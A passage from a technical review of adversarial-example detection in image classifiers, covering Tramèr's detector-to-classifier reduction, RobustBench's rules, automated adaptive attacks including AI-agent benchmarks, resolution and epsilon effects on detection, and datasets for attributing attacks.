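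The factor of two means that detection is somewhat easier than classification. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.5, some altered images would be uniformly grey, so no classifier could label them all correctly, but a detector could reject them. Tramèr also proved the reverse result, that a classifier robust at half of epsilon can be turned into a detector robust at epsilon. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within half of epsilon. It is slow, and it rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

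### Checking published scores against the proof

Tramèr used the proof to check published results, subtracting three error rates from 100% to get a minimum accuracy under attack. One CIFAR-10 detector had a 5% classification error, missed up to 19% of attacks and flagged up to 20% of clean images, which leaves at least 56%. The detector's claim covered L2 changes of up to 4, so by the proof it implied a classifier with at least 56% accuracy against changes of up to 2, where the best existing classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

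For 12 of the 14 detectors examined, the published results implied a classifier better than the best available at the time. Eight of the 14 appear below, with Tramèr's figures for each:

| Detector | Images | Limit on the attack | Accuracy implied by the detection results | Best classifier at half that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
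| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Noise test (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Low-ranked PCA patterns (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
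| Masking influential pixels (Jha and colleagues) | ImageNet | L-infinity, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Tramèr thought these groups had probably overestimated their detectors, since most of the groups had tested only fixed attacks. The other explanation, which Tramèr considered far less likely, was that they had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification.

A highly robust classifier might be easier to build if it is allowed to be very slow, in which case it would not be surprising that a detector implies one. Tramèr could not rule this out, but gave reasons to doubt it. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than by a shortage of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, while accuracy on new images stays much lower.

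The comparison also treats each result as a claim about every possible attack within epsilon. That is fair when a paper presents its detector as a security measure, but less fair when the researchers claimed only to detect the attacks they listed. A detector can do very well on those attacks without its results implying anything about classifiers.

The check does not work for papers that report only an AUROC, which cannot be converted into a useful minimum accuracy. It also does not cover adversarial patches, because patch sizes, as usually measured, cannot be added in the way the proof requires. Passing the check proves little, since Roth's detector passed, with 66% against 79%, although an attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

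Certified defences provide better support for the theory because their developers prove a minimum accuracy against every attack within a set distance, so the results do not depend on the strength of the attacks used in testing. A certified CIFAR-10 classifier had reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%. The detector thus had nearly the same accuracy as the classifier at twice the distance, as the theory predicts.

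### Why RobustBench leaves detectors out

RobustBench, the best-known attempt at a standard test, is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers, not detectors, by how many test images they still label correctly under attack. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on every entry themselves, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They compute the attack afresh for each classifier, so the procedure is fixed but the attacked images are not.

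Croce and colleagues accept a classifier only if it meets three conditions, each meant to exclude defences that stop standard attacks from working without making the classifier much harder to fool:

- **Its gradients are generally not zero.** If a model rounds its inputs, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. The part of feature squeezing that reduces the number of colours does this.
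- **It always gives the same output for the same input.** Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it leaves unclear what counts as a successful attack if the answer changes from one run to the next. Feinman's dropout uncertainty and Roth's noise test both depend on randomness.
- **It does not solve an optimisation problem for each input.** Computing gradients through such a calculation is very difficult or expensive. Hu's detector runs an attack on every image it receives, so it would break this condition.

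A detector that met all three conditions still could not be ranked on the leaderboard, because an entry must produce a score for each class and refusing to answer earns no credit.

The fixed procedure seems to work well for the classifiers it accepts. In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 entry had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest attack reported. For the next two entries, the gap was at most 0.06 percentage points. The maintainers also invite outsiders to submit tailored attacks, and AutoAttack raises a warning when its result may be unreliable. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still lists the reliability of fixed attack suites among the field's unresolved contradictions, because new kinds of attack can reorder a leaderboard.

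Croce and colleagues write that no standard test works well across defences outside the leaderboard's rules, and that each of these defences needs its own time-consuming attack. Many detectors fall into this group, so even strong advocates of standard testing offer little support for ranking them by a fixed set of attacks. Detectors also lack the accepted baseline that the leaderboard gives classifiers, against which an implausible score would stand out. Tramèr's reduction partly fills that gap by letting detectors be compared with the classifier baseline.

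### Automating the tailored attack

Much of the dispute would disappear if software could design tailored attacks, because anyone could run the same program against every detector. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) observed that experts build tailored attacks largely from reusable parts, and wrote a program that searches for a good combination. Tested on 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. So the design of tailored attacks can be automated at least in part, and some of the defences were considerably weaker than they had appeared under a fixed suite of attacks.

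In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the test items are defences, and AI agents (language models that write, run and revise code) try to break them without human help. An agent receives a defence's source code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images altered within a fixed limit. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones. A defence whose accuracy falls from 90% to 46% therefore counts as unbroken, though few people would trust it.

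The group started with 612,495 research papers, used software to narrow them down to 1,652 that might describe defences, and then selected by hand 211 varied papers with public code. They could not get most of that code to run within a few hours, often because it needed outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, including detectors, classifiers trained to resist attacks, and methods that try to clean the image first. Another 24 come from a self-study course at Google, which had rewritten published defences to be as simple as possible.

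| Agent | Real defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2025) | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2025) | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 (July 2025) | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined (July 2025) | 37% | 87% |

The July figures come from the conference version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). The defences that the agents failed to break are not necessarily strong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the form an attack needs and obtained usable gradients for 22. No agent in the March tests broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. This problem is unrelated to security and would be only a nuisance to a human expert.

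The results could also overstate the agents' abilities, since a model might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt this mattered much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably help it.

Nobody seems to have published AutoAdvExBench results for models from late 2025 or 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents. In *Claudini*, a study from March 2026, AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The researchers argue that any new defence should at least survive this kind of automated attack. Cost is also becoming a weaker objection to tailored testing. The March 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, plus a day or two of computing time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines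 scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### A recent detector tested both ways

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tested their detector against attacks made without knowledge of it and attacks tailored to it. The detector relies on the idea that an adversarial perturbation grows abruptly at a few of a network's layers rather than steadily. Across twelve combinations of dataset and network, they found at least one abnormal jump for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images they had cropped, flipped or given random noise.

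The detector cannot measure these jumps directly because it does not have the clean original. Instead, it uses small networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct the middle layers' outputs from the last layer's, and checks whether the errors are concentrated in a few layers. It also transforms the image slightly and checks whether the prediction changes more than expected from the inner outputs.

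On CIFAR-10, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack when the attack was not tailored to the detector. For the tailored attacks, Yun and colleagues took the images that the classifier originally got right and reported how many the attacker failed to turn into undetected errors.

| Tailored attack on CIFAR-10 | L-infinity limit | Attacker failed, at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
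| Orthogonal-PGD, an existing method for evading detectors | 0.01 | 75.4% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | 8/255 | 33.7% |
| Attack designed for this detector | 8/255 | 20.7% to 23.4% |
| The same attack, with an adversarially trained classifier | 8/255 | 93.3% to 93.6% |

At 8/255, the attack designed for this detector beat it on nearly four images in five. The existing method was less effective, which fits the complaint by Tramèr and colleagues that researchers often reuse an attack built for some other defence. But the AUROC and these percentages measure different things, so comparing them does not show exactly how much tailoring adds.

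The attack designed for the detector may not be the strongest possible. A setting controls how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector rather than fooling the classifier, and Yun and colleagues tried values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At a 25% false positive rate, the attack failed on 54%, 51% and 44% of images respectively. It was still improving at 1, so a higher value might work better. They say that stronger attacks on the detector remain to be tested. They also ran a gradient-free attack, which failed 97.6% of the time, but it used only the classifier's outputs and was therefore an unaware attack.

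Much of the 93% in the last row comes from the adversarially trained classifier. An older detector, BEYOND, improved from 19% to 93% when paired with such a classifier, at 25% false positives. Tramèr's reduction gives a rough way to judge the new claim. If the classifier gets 90% of clean images right, about 84% of all images survive the attack, and subtracting 5% for false alarms leaves 79%. That would imply a classifier with 79% accuracy at 4/255, about the same as the best one Tramèr could find in 2021. The claim is ambitious, but unlike most of those Tramèr examined, it would not require a breakthrough.

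## How attack strength and image size change detection scores

Many of the scores so far come from attacks with a limit of 8/255 on images 32 pixels wide. Changing either the limit or the image size can lower a detector's score from nearly perfect to chance. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2022) varied both and concluded that the standard test of robust classifiers is a poor indicator of robustness in practice.

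### A detector built on wave patterns

All the networks used the WideResNet28-10 design, and none had adversarial training. They were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits sorted by four hair colours. The ImageNet photographs and the portraits were shrunk to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side, so that the same subjects appear at each size. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, and AutoAttack.

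The detector uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from gradual changes across the whole picture to sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. It keeps the strength of each wave and ignores its position, which gives 3,072 numbers for a 32×32 colour image. A simple classifier, either logistic regression or a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined), then learns to separate clean images from attacked ones. One version works on the input image and another on the outputs of the network's inner layers.

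AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, passing on only the images that the earlier ones failed to fool the network with. Since ordinary PGD alone fooled the CIFAR-10 network 99.3% of the time, nearly all the "AutoAttack" images in this study probably came from the first attack, a version of PGD. This matters because detection scores can vary widely among the four attacks, as Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) found when they ran each separately on CIFAR-10 in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*. The input-image detector had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.91 on the two versions of PGD, but 0.64 on Square Attack and 0.60 on FAB, which looks for the smallest change that works. With adversarial images as the positive class, flagging half of a balanced test set at random gives an F1 of about 0.5.

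### Success under detection

Lorenz's group wanted to know how often an attack both fools the classifier and gets past the detector. They multiplied two rates:

success under detection = attack success rate × detector's miss rate

These are the results on CIFAR-10 for the random forest on input images:

| Attack | Attack success | Miss rate | Success under detection | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
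| FGSM | 95.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.977 | 4.7% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.952 | 10.0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.963 | 7.7% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 0.495 | 42.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 0.538 | 56.0% |

By this measure, AutoAttack fails against even a simple detector, while DeepFool succeeds about half the time. But the measure excludes false positives. Lorenz and colleagues do not report them, so those in the last column are calculated from F1. The miss rates are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests a test set of 300 adversarial and 300 clean images. For DeepFool, the detector missed 160 adversarial images and caught 140. F1 is twice the number caught, divided by that same figure plus the misses and the false positives (FP). Solving 280 / (280 + 160 + FP) = 0.495 gives 126 false positives, or 42% of the clean images.

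The DeepFool detector flagged 47% of the DeepFool images and 42% of the clean ones, while the Carlini-Wagner detector flagged 57% of the Carlini-Wagner images and 56% of the clean ones. Both were close to guessing. The Carlini-Wagner detector missed fewer adversarial images (43%, compared with 53%) because it flagged more images of both kinds, so the difference does not mean that Carlini-Wagner images are easier to detect.

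Some of the other results are more misleading still. On CIFAR-100, success under detection for Carlini-Wagner was only 10.3%, which looks like a good defence. The F1 of 0.642 implies that the detector flagged 89.7% of the adversarial images and also 89.7% of the clean ones. On ImageNet at 128 pixels, the logistic regression detector missed no DeepFool images, because it flagged every image in the test set. (The paper leaves the success figure blank in that case.)

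An attack that the detector cannot distinguish from clean images is also more dangerous than a miss rate near 50% suggests. If the operator lowered the false positive rate to a usable 5%, a detector that was only guessing would miss about 95% of the attacks.

The same caution applies to the 2021 paper's headline figure of 99.3% "detection accuracy" on full-size ImageNet photographs. This figure is the share of adversarial images detected, and the F1 of 0.871 implies that the detector also flagged about 29% of the clean photographs.

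### Smaller epsilons

One obvious objection is that 8/255 is a large limit and that AutoAttack would be harder to detect at a smaller one. Lorenz's group tested this too. On CIFAR-10, again with the random forest on input images, they got these results:

| AutoAttack limit | Attack success | Miss rate | Success under detection | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
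| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 16.3% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 28.0% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 26.3% | 14.9% | 38.0% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 41.3% | 9.6% | 52.7% |

Both the detector and the attack get worse as epsilon shrinks. Of the five limits, 1/255 is the best for the attacker, but only 15% of attempts there both fool the classifier and evade the detector. DeepFool reaches 53% at a similar false positive rate, so the group's claim that other attacks beat AutoAttack holds on CIFAR-10 even when the attacker picks the best epsilon.

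On larger photographs the attacker no longer faces this trade-off. At 128 pixels and 1/255, AutoAttack still fooled the ImageNet classifier every time, while the detector flagged 53% of the attacked images and 50% of the clean ones. The 2021 paper reported similar results on full-size ImageNet, where the attack worked 96.9% of the time even at 0.5/255. Smaller limits would be unrealistic because saving an image in the usual format rounds each pixel value to the nearest 1/255, which erases such small changes.

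AutoAttack images are easy to detect from their pixels mainly because the default perturbation limit is high. The inner layers contain more evidence of an attack than the pixels do. At 128 pixels and a limit of 1/255, the version of the detector that uses these layers caught 93% of AutoAttack images, with 38% false positives. For DeepFool, it flagged 53% of both attacked and clean images.

### Larger images

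The next table shows detection results for AutoAttack at 8/255 on images of different sizes. The attack always fooled the classifier, so the miss rate is also the attack's success rate under detection. Accuracy is the share of the 600 test images that the detector labelled correctly.

| Images | Size (pixels) | Miss rate | False positive rate | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 32 | 11.0% | 34.0% | 77.5% |
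| ImageNet | 64 | 4.3% | 39.3% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet | 128 | 0.7% | 33.0% | 83.2% |
| Faces | 32 | 21.7% | 32.7% | 72.8% |
| Faces | 64 | 5.7% | 28.7% | 82.8% |
| Faces | 128 | 0% | 15.3% | 92.3% |

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that AutoAttack becomes less effective as images grow. The faces support this clearly. On ImageNet, most of the drop from 11% to 4.3% comes from the detector flagging more images of both kinds, and it labelled only four more of the 600 correctly at 64 pixels than at 32. The improvement from 64 to 128 pixels is more convincing. (Another table in the same paper gives a miss rate of 23% for 128-pixel faces at 8/255 and 0% at 4/255. Those two rows are probably swapped, since the weaker attack should not be easier to detect.)

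DeepFool's success under detection on ImageNet changed little across the three image sizes (53%, 48% and 52%), and Carlini-Wagner's fell from 48% to 46% to 41%. The detector did no better than chance on these attacks at any size, so the results are not evidence about whether size matters, although the paper describes the attacks as keeping their strength at every size. At 128 pixels, for example, the detector flagged 58.7% of the Carlini-Wagner images and 58.7% of the clean ones.

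A likely reason for AutoAttack's decline is that a fixed epsilon allows the same change to every pixel regardless of image size. A 128×128 image has sixteen times as many pixels as a 32×32 one, which gives the detector more evidence of the attack, just as a coin's bias is easier to detect after 1,600 tosses than after 100. The largest possible L2 change at an epsilon of 8/255 also grows, from 1.74 to 6.96.

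The change per pixel that an attacker needs gets smaller as images get larger. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures, each at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They attacked each network with PGD, tuned to find the smallest change that worked, and recorded the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images. For the most robust networks, this fell by a factor of about 6 on food and more than 20 on the AI-generated pictures from 64 to 400 pixels.

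For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the food photographs, the typical change per pixel needed to fool the model (the square root of the reported figure) fell from 0.94 units out of 255 at 64 pixels to 0.33 at 400 pixels. An attack that moves every pixel by 8 units is therefore about 9 times larger than necessary at 64 pixels and 24 times at 400. Some of the smallest changes might be lost to rounding. The study did not test detectors, but it suggests that an attacker who keeps the perturbation as small as possible leaves a fainter trace on each pixel of a large image, unlike one who always uses 8/255.

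Recent papers report high detection scores on large photographs. *Provable Adversarial Detection* gives accuracies and AUROCs of mostly 0.98 to 0.99 on ImageNet against six attacks. Comparing these scores with results on CIFAR-10 would not isolate the effect of resolution, because the two datasets also differ in their subjects. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) isolates this effect for the related task of detecting AI-generated images. It reports that generated medical scans became easier to tell from real ones as the size rose from 32 to 128 pixels, probably because the generator left more errors in the fine detail.

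### Is 8/255 too strong?

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that attacks at 8/255 are "unrealistically strong" and that results on CIFAR-10 do not carry over to larger images. They worried that RobustBench's ranking of classifiers under such attacks might hold back defences that would be useful in practice.

RobustBench ranks only classifiers. Croce and colleagues set perturbation limits small enough that the true label should not change, and they did not design the benchmark to test whether attacks escape a detector. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) argues that AutoAttack needs modifying before it can test detectors. One successful attack is enough to count against a classifier, so it doesn't matter which of AutoAttack's components succeeds, whereas a detector has to catch every successful version of an image.

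Another reason to test at a high limit is that a classifier able to withstand every change up to 8/255 also withstands every smaller one, including those that a detector would miss. However, the test may give very low scores to classifiers that would withstand small changes.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Beyond Accuracy*, which compared 326 ImageNet classifiers. Average robustness, measured relative to accuracy on clean images, was 0.20 under FGSM and PGD but only 0.04 under AutoAttack. They used FGSM and PGD for their main results and cited the Lorenz group's criticism as one reason. That is an odd reason, since the Fourier detector also caught every FGSM and PGD image on CIFAR-10. Most of their general conclusions were the same with either choice, but the correlation between the two robustness rankings was only 0.64.

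Studies with people give the objection some support. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people looked at bird photographs 224 pixels wide and said whether each had been altered. They spotted more than 80% of the alterations at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but did poorly at the smaller limits. They had seen examples and knew what to look for, so a casual viewer would presumably notice less. In the same paper, AutoAttack at 1/255 cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy on these photographs from 73.7% to 0.15%, so an attacker would have little reason to use a more visible setting.

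The assumption that the true label stays the same also fails sometimes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people AutoAttack images that had fooled their best CIFAR-10 classifier. They estimated from this small study that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the adversarial images at 8/255. This estimate may be too high for the undefended networks that Lorenz's group attacked, because the study's classifier was highly robust and attacks on robust networks tend to produce images that also fool people.

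There is a strong case against testing detectors only at 8/255. A detector can score perfectly at that strength and do no better than guessing at 1/255, and on large photographs the 1/255 attack works just as well.

### The kind of image

Image content affects detection even when image size stays the same. In the Lorenz experiments, the random forest on input images was 96% accurate on CIFAR-10, 78% on ImageNet and 73% on faces, all with 32-pixel images, the same network design and AutoAttack at 8/255. At 128 pixels, it did better on faces than on ImageNet.

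Medical scans are the best-known case of images on which attacks seem easy to detect. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked ResNet-50 classifiers for retina photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs, all 224 pixels wide. (This is the Ma behind LID.) At 1/255, PGD cut accuracy from between 88% and 94% to below 0.5% on all three. They then tested several detectors against FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The table gives each detector's lowest AUROC across the four attacks:

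| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Random forest on a late layer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| LID | 0.942 | 0.784 | 0.648 |

The first two rows support the claim that these attacks are easy to detect, but LID did badly against FGSM on skin photographs. The skin test was small, with 107 images before the attacks.

Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on FGSM or PGD and tested them on the other attacks, and every AUROC was 1.000. On skin photographs, a detector trained on PGD therefore detected FGSM better than one trained on FGSM, which had scored 0.987. This may be because the transfer test used the same source photographs for training and testing, while the main test kept them apart, so a random forest could have memorized the clean images.

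They suggest that medical classifiers respond to a small area, such as a lesion, and that an attack increases activity across the rest of the image, where there is normally little. This is plausible, but their comparison with ordinary photographs relied on earlier studies with different networks and often much smaller images. Their classifiers also chose between only two classes. Any of these differences could have made detection easier. They expected an attack aimed at the diseased area might fool both the classifier and the detector.

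## Datasets labelled with the attack that made each example

Detection scores often depend on which attack made the test images, which suggests that different attacks leave different traces. Several research groups have used these traces to work out how an attacker made an image, and have built datasets for this purpose. A few adversarial text datasets also include labels for the attack that made each example.

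### What investigators want to recover

An investigator with an adversarial image would want to know which algorithm produced it, with which settings, and against which victim classifier. In July 2020, the US military research agency DARPA announced Reverse Engineering of Deceptions, a programme to recover such information automatically. The programme's first phase was to produce algorithms that identify the tools behind a deception, and its second was to build databases of those tools, according to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020). The programme also covered falsified video and other media. DARPA funded two of the datasets below, the 17-class set and the one for model parsing.

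Goebel and colleagues suggest that knowing an attack's algorithm and settings could help a defender retrain the classifier against it. Wang, Li and colleagues point out in *Uncovering Distortion Differences* (2024) that the type of algorithm also indicates what the attacker knew. Some attacks need the model's gradients, some need its score for each class, and some need only its final answer. A company that found a score-based attack could stop publishing scores. The inference is weaker for gradient-based attacks, because the attacker may have computed the gradients on a substitute model.

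In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, a team at MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, had the more ambitious goal of linking an attack to a known group. Investigators of ordinary cyberattacks do this using malware and working habits, and the team hoped that adversarial examples could provide similar clues.

The investigator has the adversarial image but not the perturbation, so most attribution methods try to estimate the perturbation first. Researchers can train and check such a method only if they have kept the true perturbation or the clean image needed to calculate it. Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) gave this reason in *PRAT* for storing a dataset, even though attack libraries can generate adversarial examples on demand.

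Because rerunning a recipe may not reproduce the same perturbation, a full record would include the clean original, the perturbation, the software version, every setting, the victim model's weights, and whether the attack succeeded. For AutoAttack, it would also include which component attack produced the image, since Square Attack images look very different from PGD images.

### Three studies from 2021

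The MITRE team attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They used three victim architectures (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) and several settings for each attack, then trained a small network to identify the source of each image. Every question in this table had three possible answers, so chance accuracy is 33%. Ranges are across victims, except in the third row, where they are across attacks.

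| Question | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Which attack, all under L2? | 70% to 78% | 66% to 78% |
| Which attack, with DeepFool and FGSM under L-infinity? | 50% to 58% | 99% to 100% |
| Which victim? | 50% to 83% | 84% to 100% |
| Which DeepFool setting, under L2? | 32% to 33% | 49% |
| Which FGSM epsilon, under L-infinity? | 67% to 70% | 32% |

The last MNIST result is suspicious. The three epsilons, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2, should produce clearly different greys on a black background, but accuracy was 32% for all three victim models, which looks more like a training failure than a missing signal. The team treated it as a limit of their method and left the differences between MNIST and CIFAR-10 for later work.

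They also assumed that each input was already known to be adversarial, and they had no "unknown" class. They tried to check whether the network was merely recognising the size of the perturbation, but the groups they compared were too unequal to support a conclusion.

Goebel and colleagues used ImageNet photographs resized to 256 by 256 pixels. Their training set had 13 classes, one for clean photographs and six for each of two victim models, VGG16 and ResNet-50. The six were two settings of FGSM and four of PGD. A network given the pixels directly chose the right class 92.8% of the time, but it labelled 13.6% of the clean photographs as attacked, usually by the weaker FGSM setting against VGG16.

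They tried two ways of processing the image first. One counts how often each pair of brightness values occurs in neighbouring pixels, since a perturbation tends to make neighbours differ more. This lowered the share of clean photographs mistaken for attacks to 5.9%, but made it harder to identify which model had been attacked. The network attributed 75% of the weakest FGSM images made against VGG16 to the same attack on ResNet-50.

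Goebel and colleagues also estimated settings that were absent from training. For example, they trained on step sizes of 1 and 3 and tested on 2 as well. The estimate is an average of the training values, weighted by the network's outputs, so outputs of 0.7 for a step of 1 and 0.3 for a step of 3 give 1.6. Because it is an average, the estimate cannot fall outside the range of the training values.

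Predicting the number of PGD steps, which was 8, 12 or 16, did not work. The root-mean-square error was between 3.4 and 4.2 steps, depending on how the image was processed. Always answering 12 would give an error of about 3.3 if the three values were equally common.

The third study, *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021), introduced a method called REDRL. One network produces an approximate reconstruction of the clean image from the attacked one. Subtracting the reconstruction from the attacked image gives an estimate of the perturbation, and a second network uses this estimate and the attacked image to identify the attack. The data were CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet images, either clean or altered by PGD, DeepFool, two versions of Carlini-Wagner or a patch attack. The attacks targeted four models for each dataset.

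| Images | From the image alone | With the true perturbation | With the estimated perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.4% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

A clean image has a perturbation of zero, so the true perturbation identifies the clean class. Without the perturbation, the network recognised only 12% of the clean CIFAR-10 images. With REDRL's estimate of it, the network recognised all of them, so REDRL had learned to output almost no perturbation for clean images. The estimate worked less well for Carlini-Wagner on Tiny-ImageNet, where the network identified the L2 version 66% of the time, compared with 96% when given the true perturbation.

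REDRL identified 99.9% of the patch images on CIFAR-10, but the result is less impressive because most of the attacks had failed. The victim classifiers still labelled 76% to 80% of those images correctly. Souri and colleagues had limited the patches to pixel changes of 4, 8 or 16 out of 255, which made them far fainter than the banana and toaster patches used to test detectors.

*Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) uses a similar denoising approach but also aims to recover the regions of the image that mattered to the attack. An investigator could use those regions to guess what the attacker was trying to change.

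### Where the traces come from

Wang and colleagues attribute several of the differences between attacks to how the algorithms search. Carlini-Wagner starts from the original photograph and follows the true gradient, so it mostly changes the object that the classifier relies on. In one photograph of a horse, 96% of the perturbation lay inside a box around the animal. The Boundary attack starts from an image that is already misclassified and takes random steps towards the original. In the same photograph, 80% of its perturbation lay inside the box, and noise was spread across the scene.

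ZOO, a score-based attack, estimates the gradient a few pixels at a time and leaves scattered bright dots. Square Attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide and pastes squares over them. PGD moves each pixel in steps of fixed size, so its changes cluster at a few values.

Wang's group then made two variants of the Carlini-Wagner attack, one that used estimated gradients and one that started from random noise. A network told the three versions apart 96% of the time. A small change to the code can therefore leave a different trace, so a network trained on the public version of a tool might not recognise an attacker's modified copy.

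In many detection tests, each attack's successes come from different photographs, so a network can identify the attack by the kind of photograph. Wang and colleagues prevented this by keeping a photograph in the dataset only if every attack in the comparison had fooled the classifier on it. The rule also excludes photographs that are hard to attack.

They sorted CIFAR-10 attacks into gradient-based, score-based and decision-based families. With AutoAttack representing the gradient-based family, the network's accuracy was 83.4% under L2 and 97.4% under L-infinity. But each of these tests included only one attack per family, so the network may have learned to recognise three particular attacks rather than the families. A test of family recognition would need to use other attacks from the same families.

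### The 17-class set

Nicholson treated each combination of attack and epsilon as a separate class. The images came from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the attacked model was a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet.

| Attack | Values of epsilon | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 | 4 |
| PGD, L-infinity | 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 | 4 |
| PGD, L2 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 | 4 |
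| Square Attack, L-infinity | 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 | 4 |
| Universal patch | none | 1 |

The set contains only successful attacks, with 124,156 images for training and 52,283 for testing. The training total seems inconsistent with the statement that the training set came from 1,000 photographs, since one version of each photograph per class would make only 17,000 images.

Guessing at random would be right 5.9% of the time. Nicholson trained networks on different inputs, and repeated some of the tests after adding four more PGD classes with L2 limits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4:

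| What the network received | 17 classes | 21 classes |
|---|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Perturbation estimated with JPEG | 85.1% | 72.1% |
| Perturbation estimated with compressed sensing | 55.4% | not reported |
| Adversarial image alone | 54.8% | not reported |

The first row is an upper limit that a defender cannot reach, because only the attacker has the true perturbation. A network that works directly on the image gets 54.8%, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points across four training runs, compared with 0.8 for the JPEG method.

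A defender who has only the attacked image can also reach the 85.1%. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which makes up much of an adversarial perturbation. The method therefore estimates the perturbation by compressing the attacked image and subtracting the result from the uncompressed version. If an attack raised a pixel from 120 to 123 and JPEG lowers it to 121, the estimated perturbation is 2. The estimate also includes real detail that JPEG removed, such as fur or grass, which helps explain why small perturbations were harder to identify.

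The drop to 72.1% in the last column shows how much the score depends on the spacing of the classes. The network mostly confused PGD images with similar epsilons. For an investigator, mistaking an epsilon of 0.3 for 0.4 may matter much less than mistaking PGD for Square Attack, but each counts as one error.

The set also has no clean class, so an attribution network trained on it must label every image with an attack. Suppose a detector with a 5% false positive rate checks 10,000 images, ten of which are adversarial. It would pass about 500 clean images and at most ten adversarial ones to the network, so nearly all the attack labels would be wrong.

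### The Adversarial Identification Dataset

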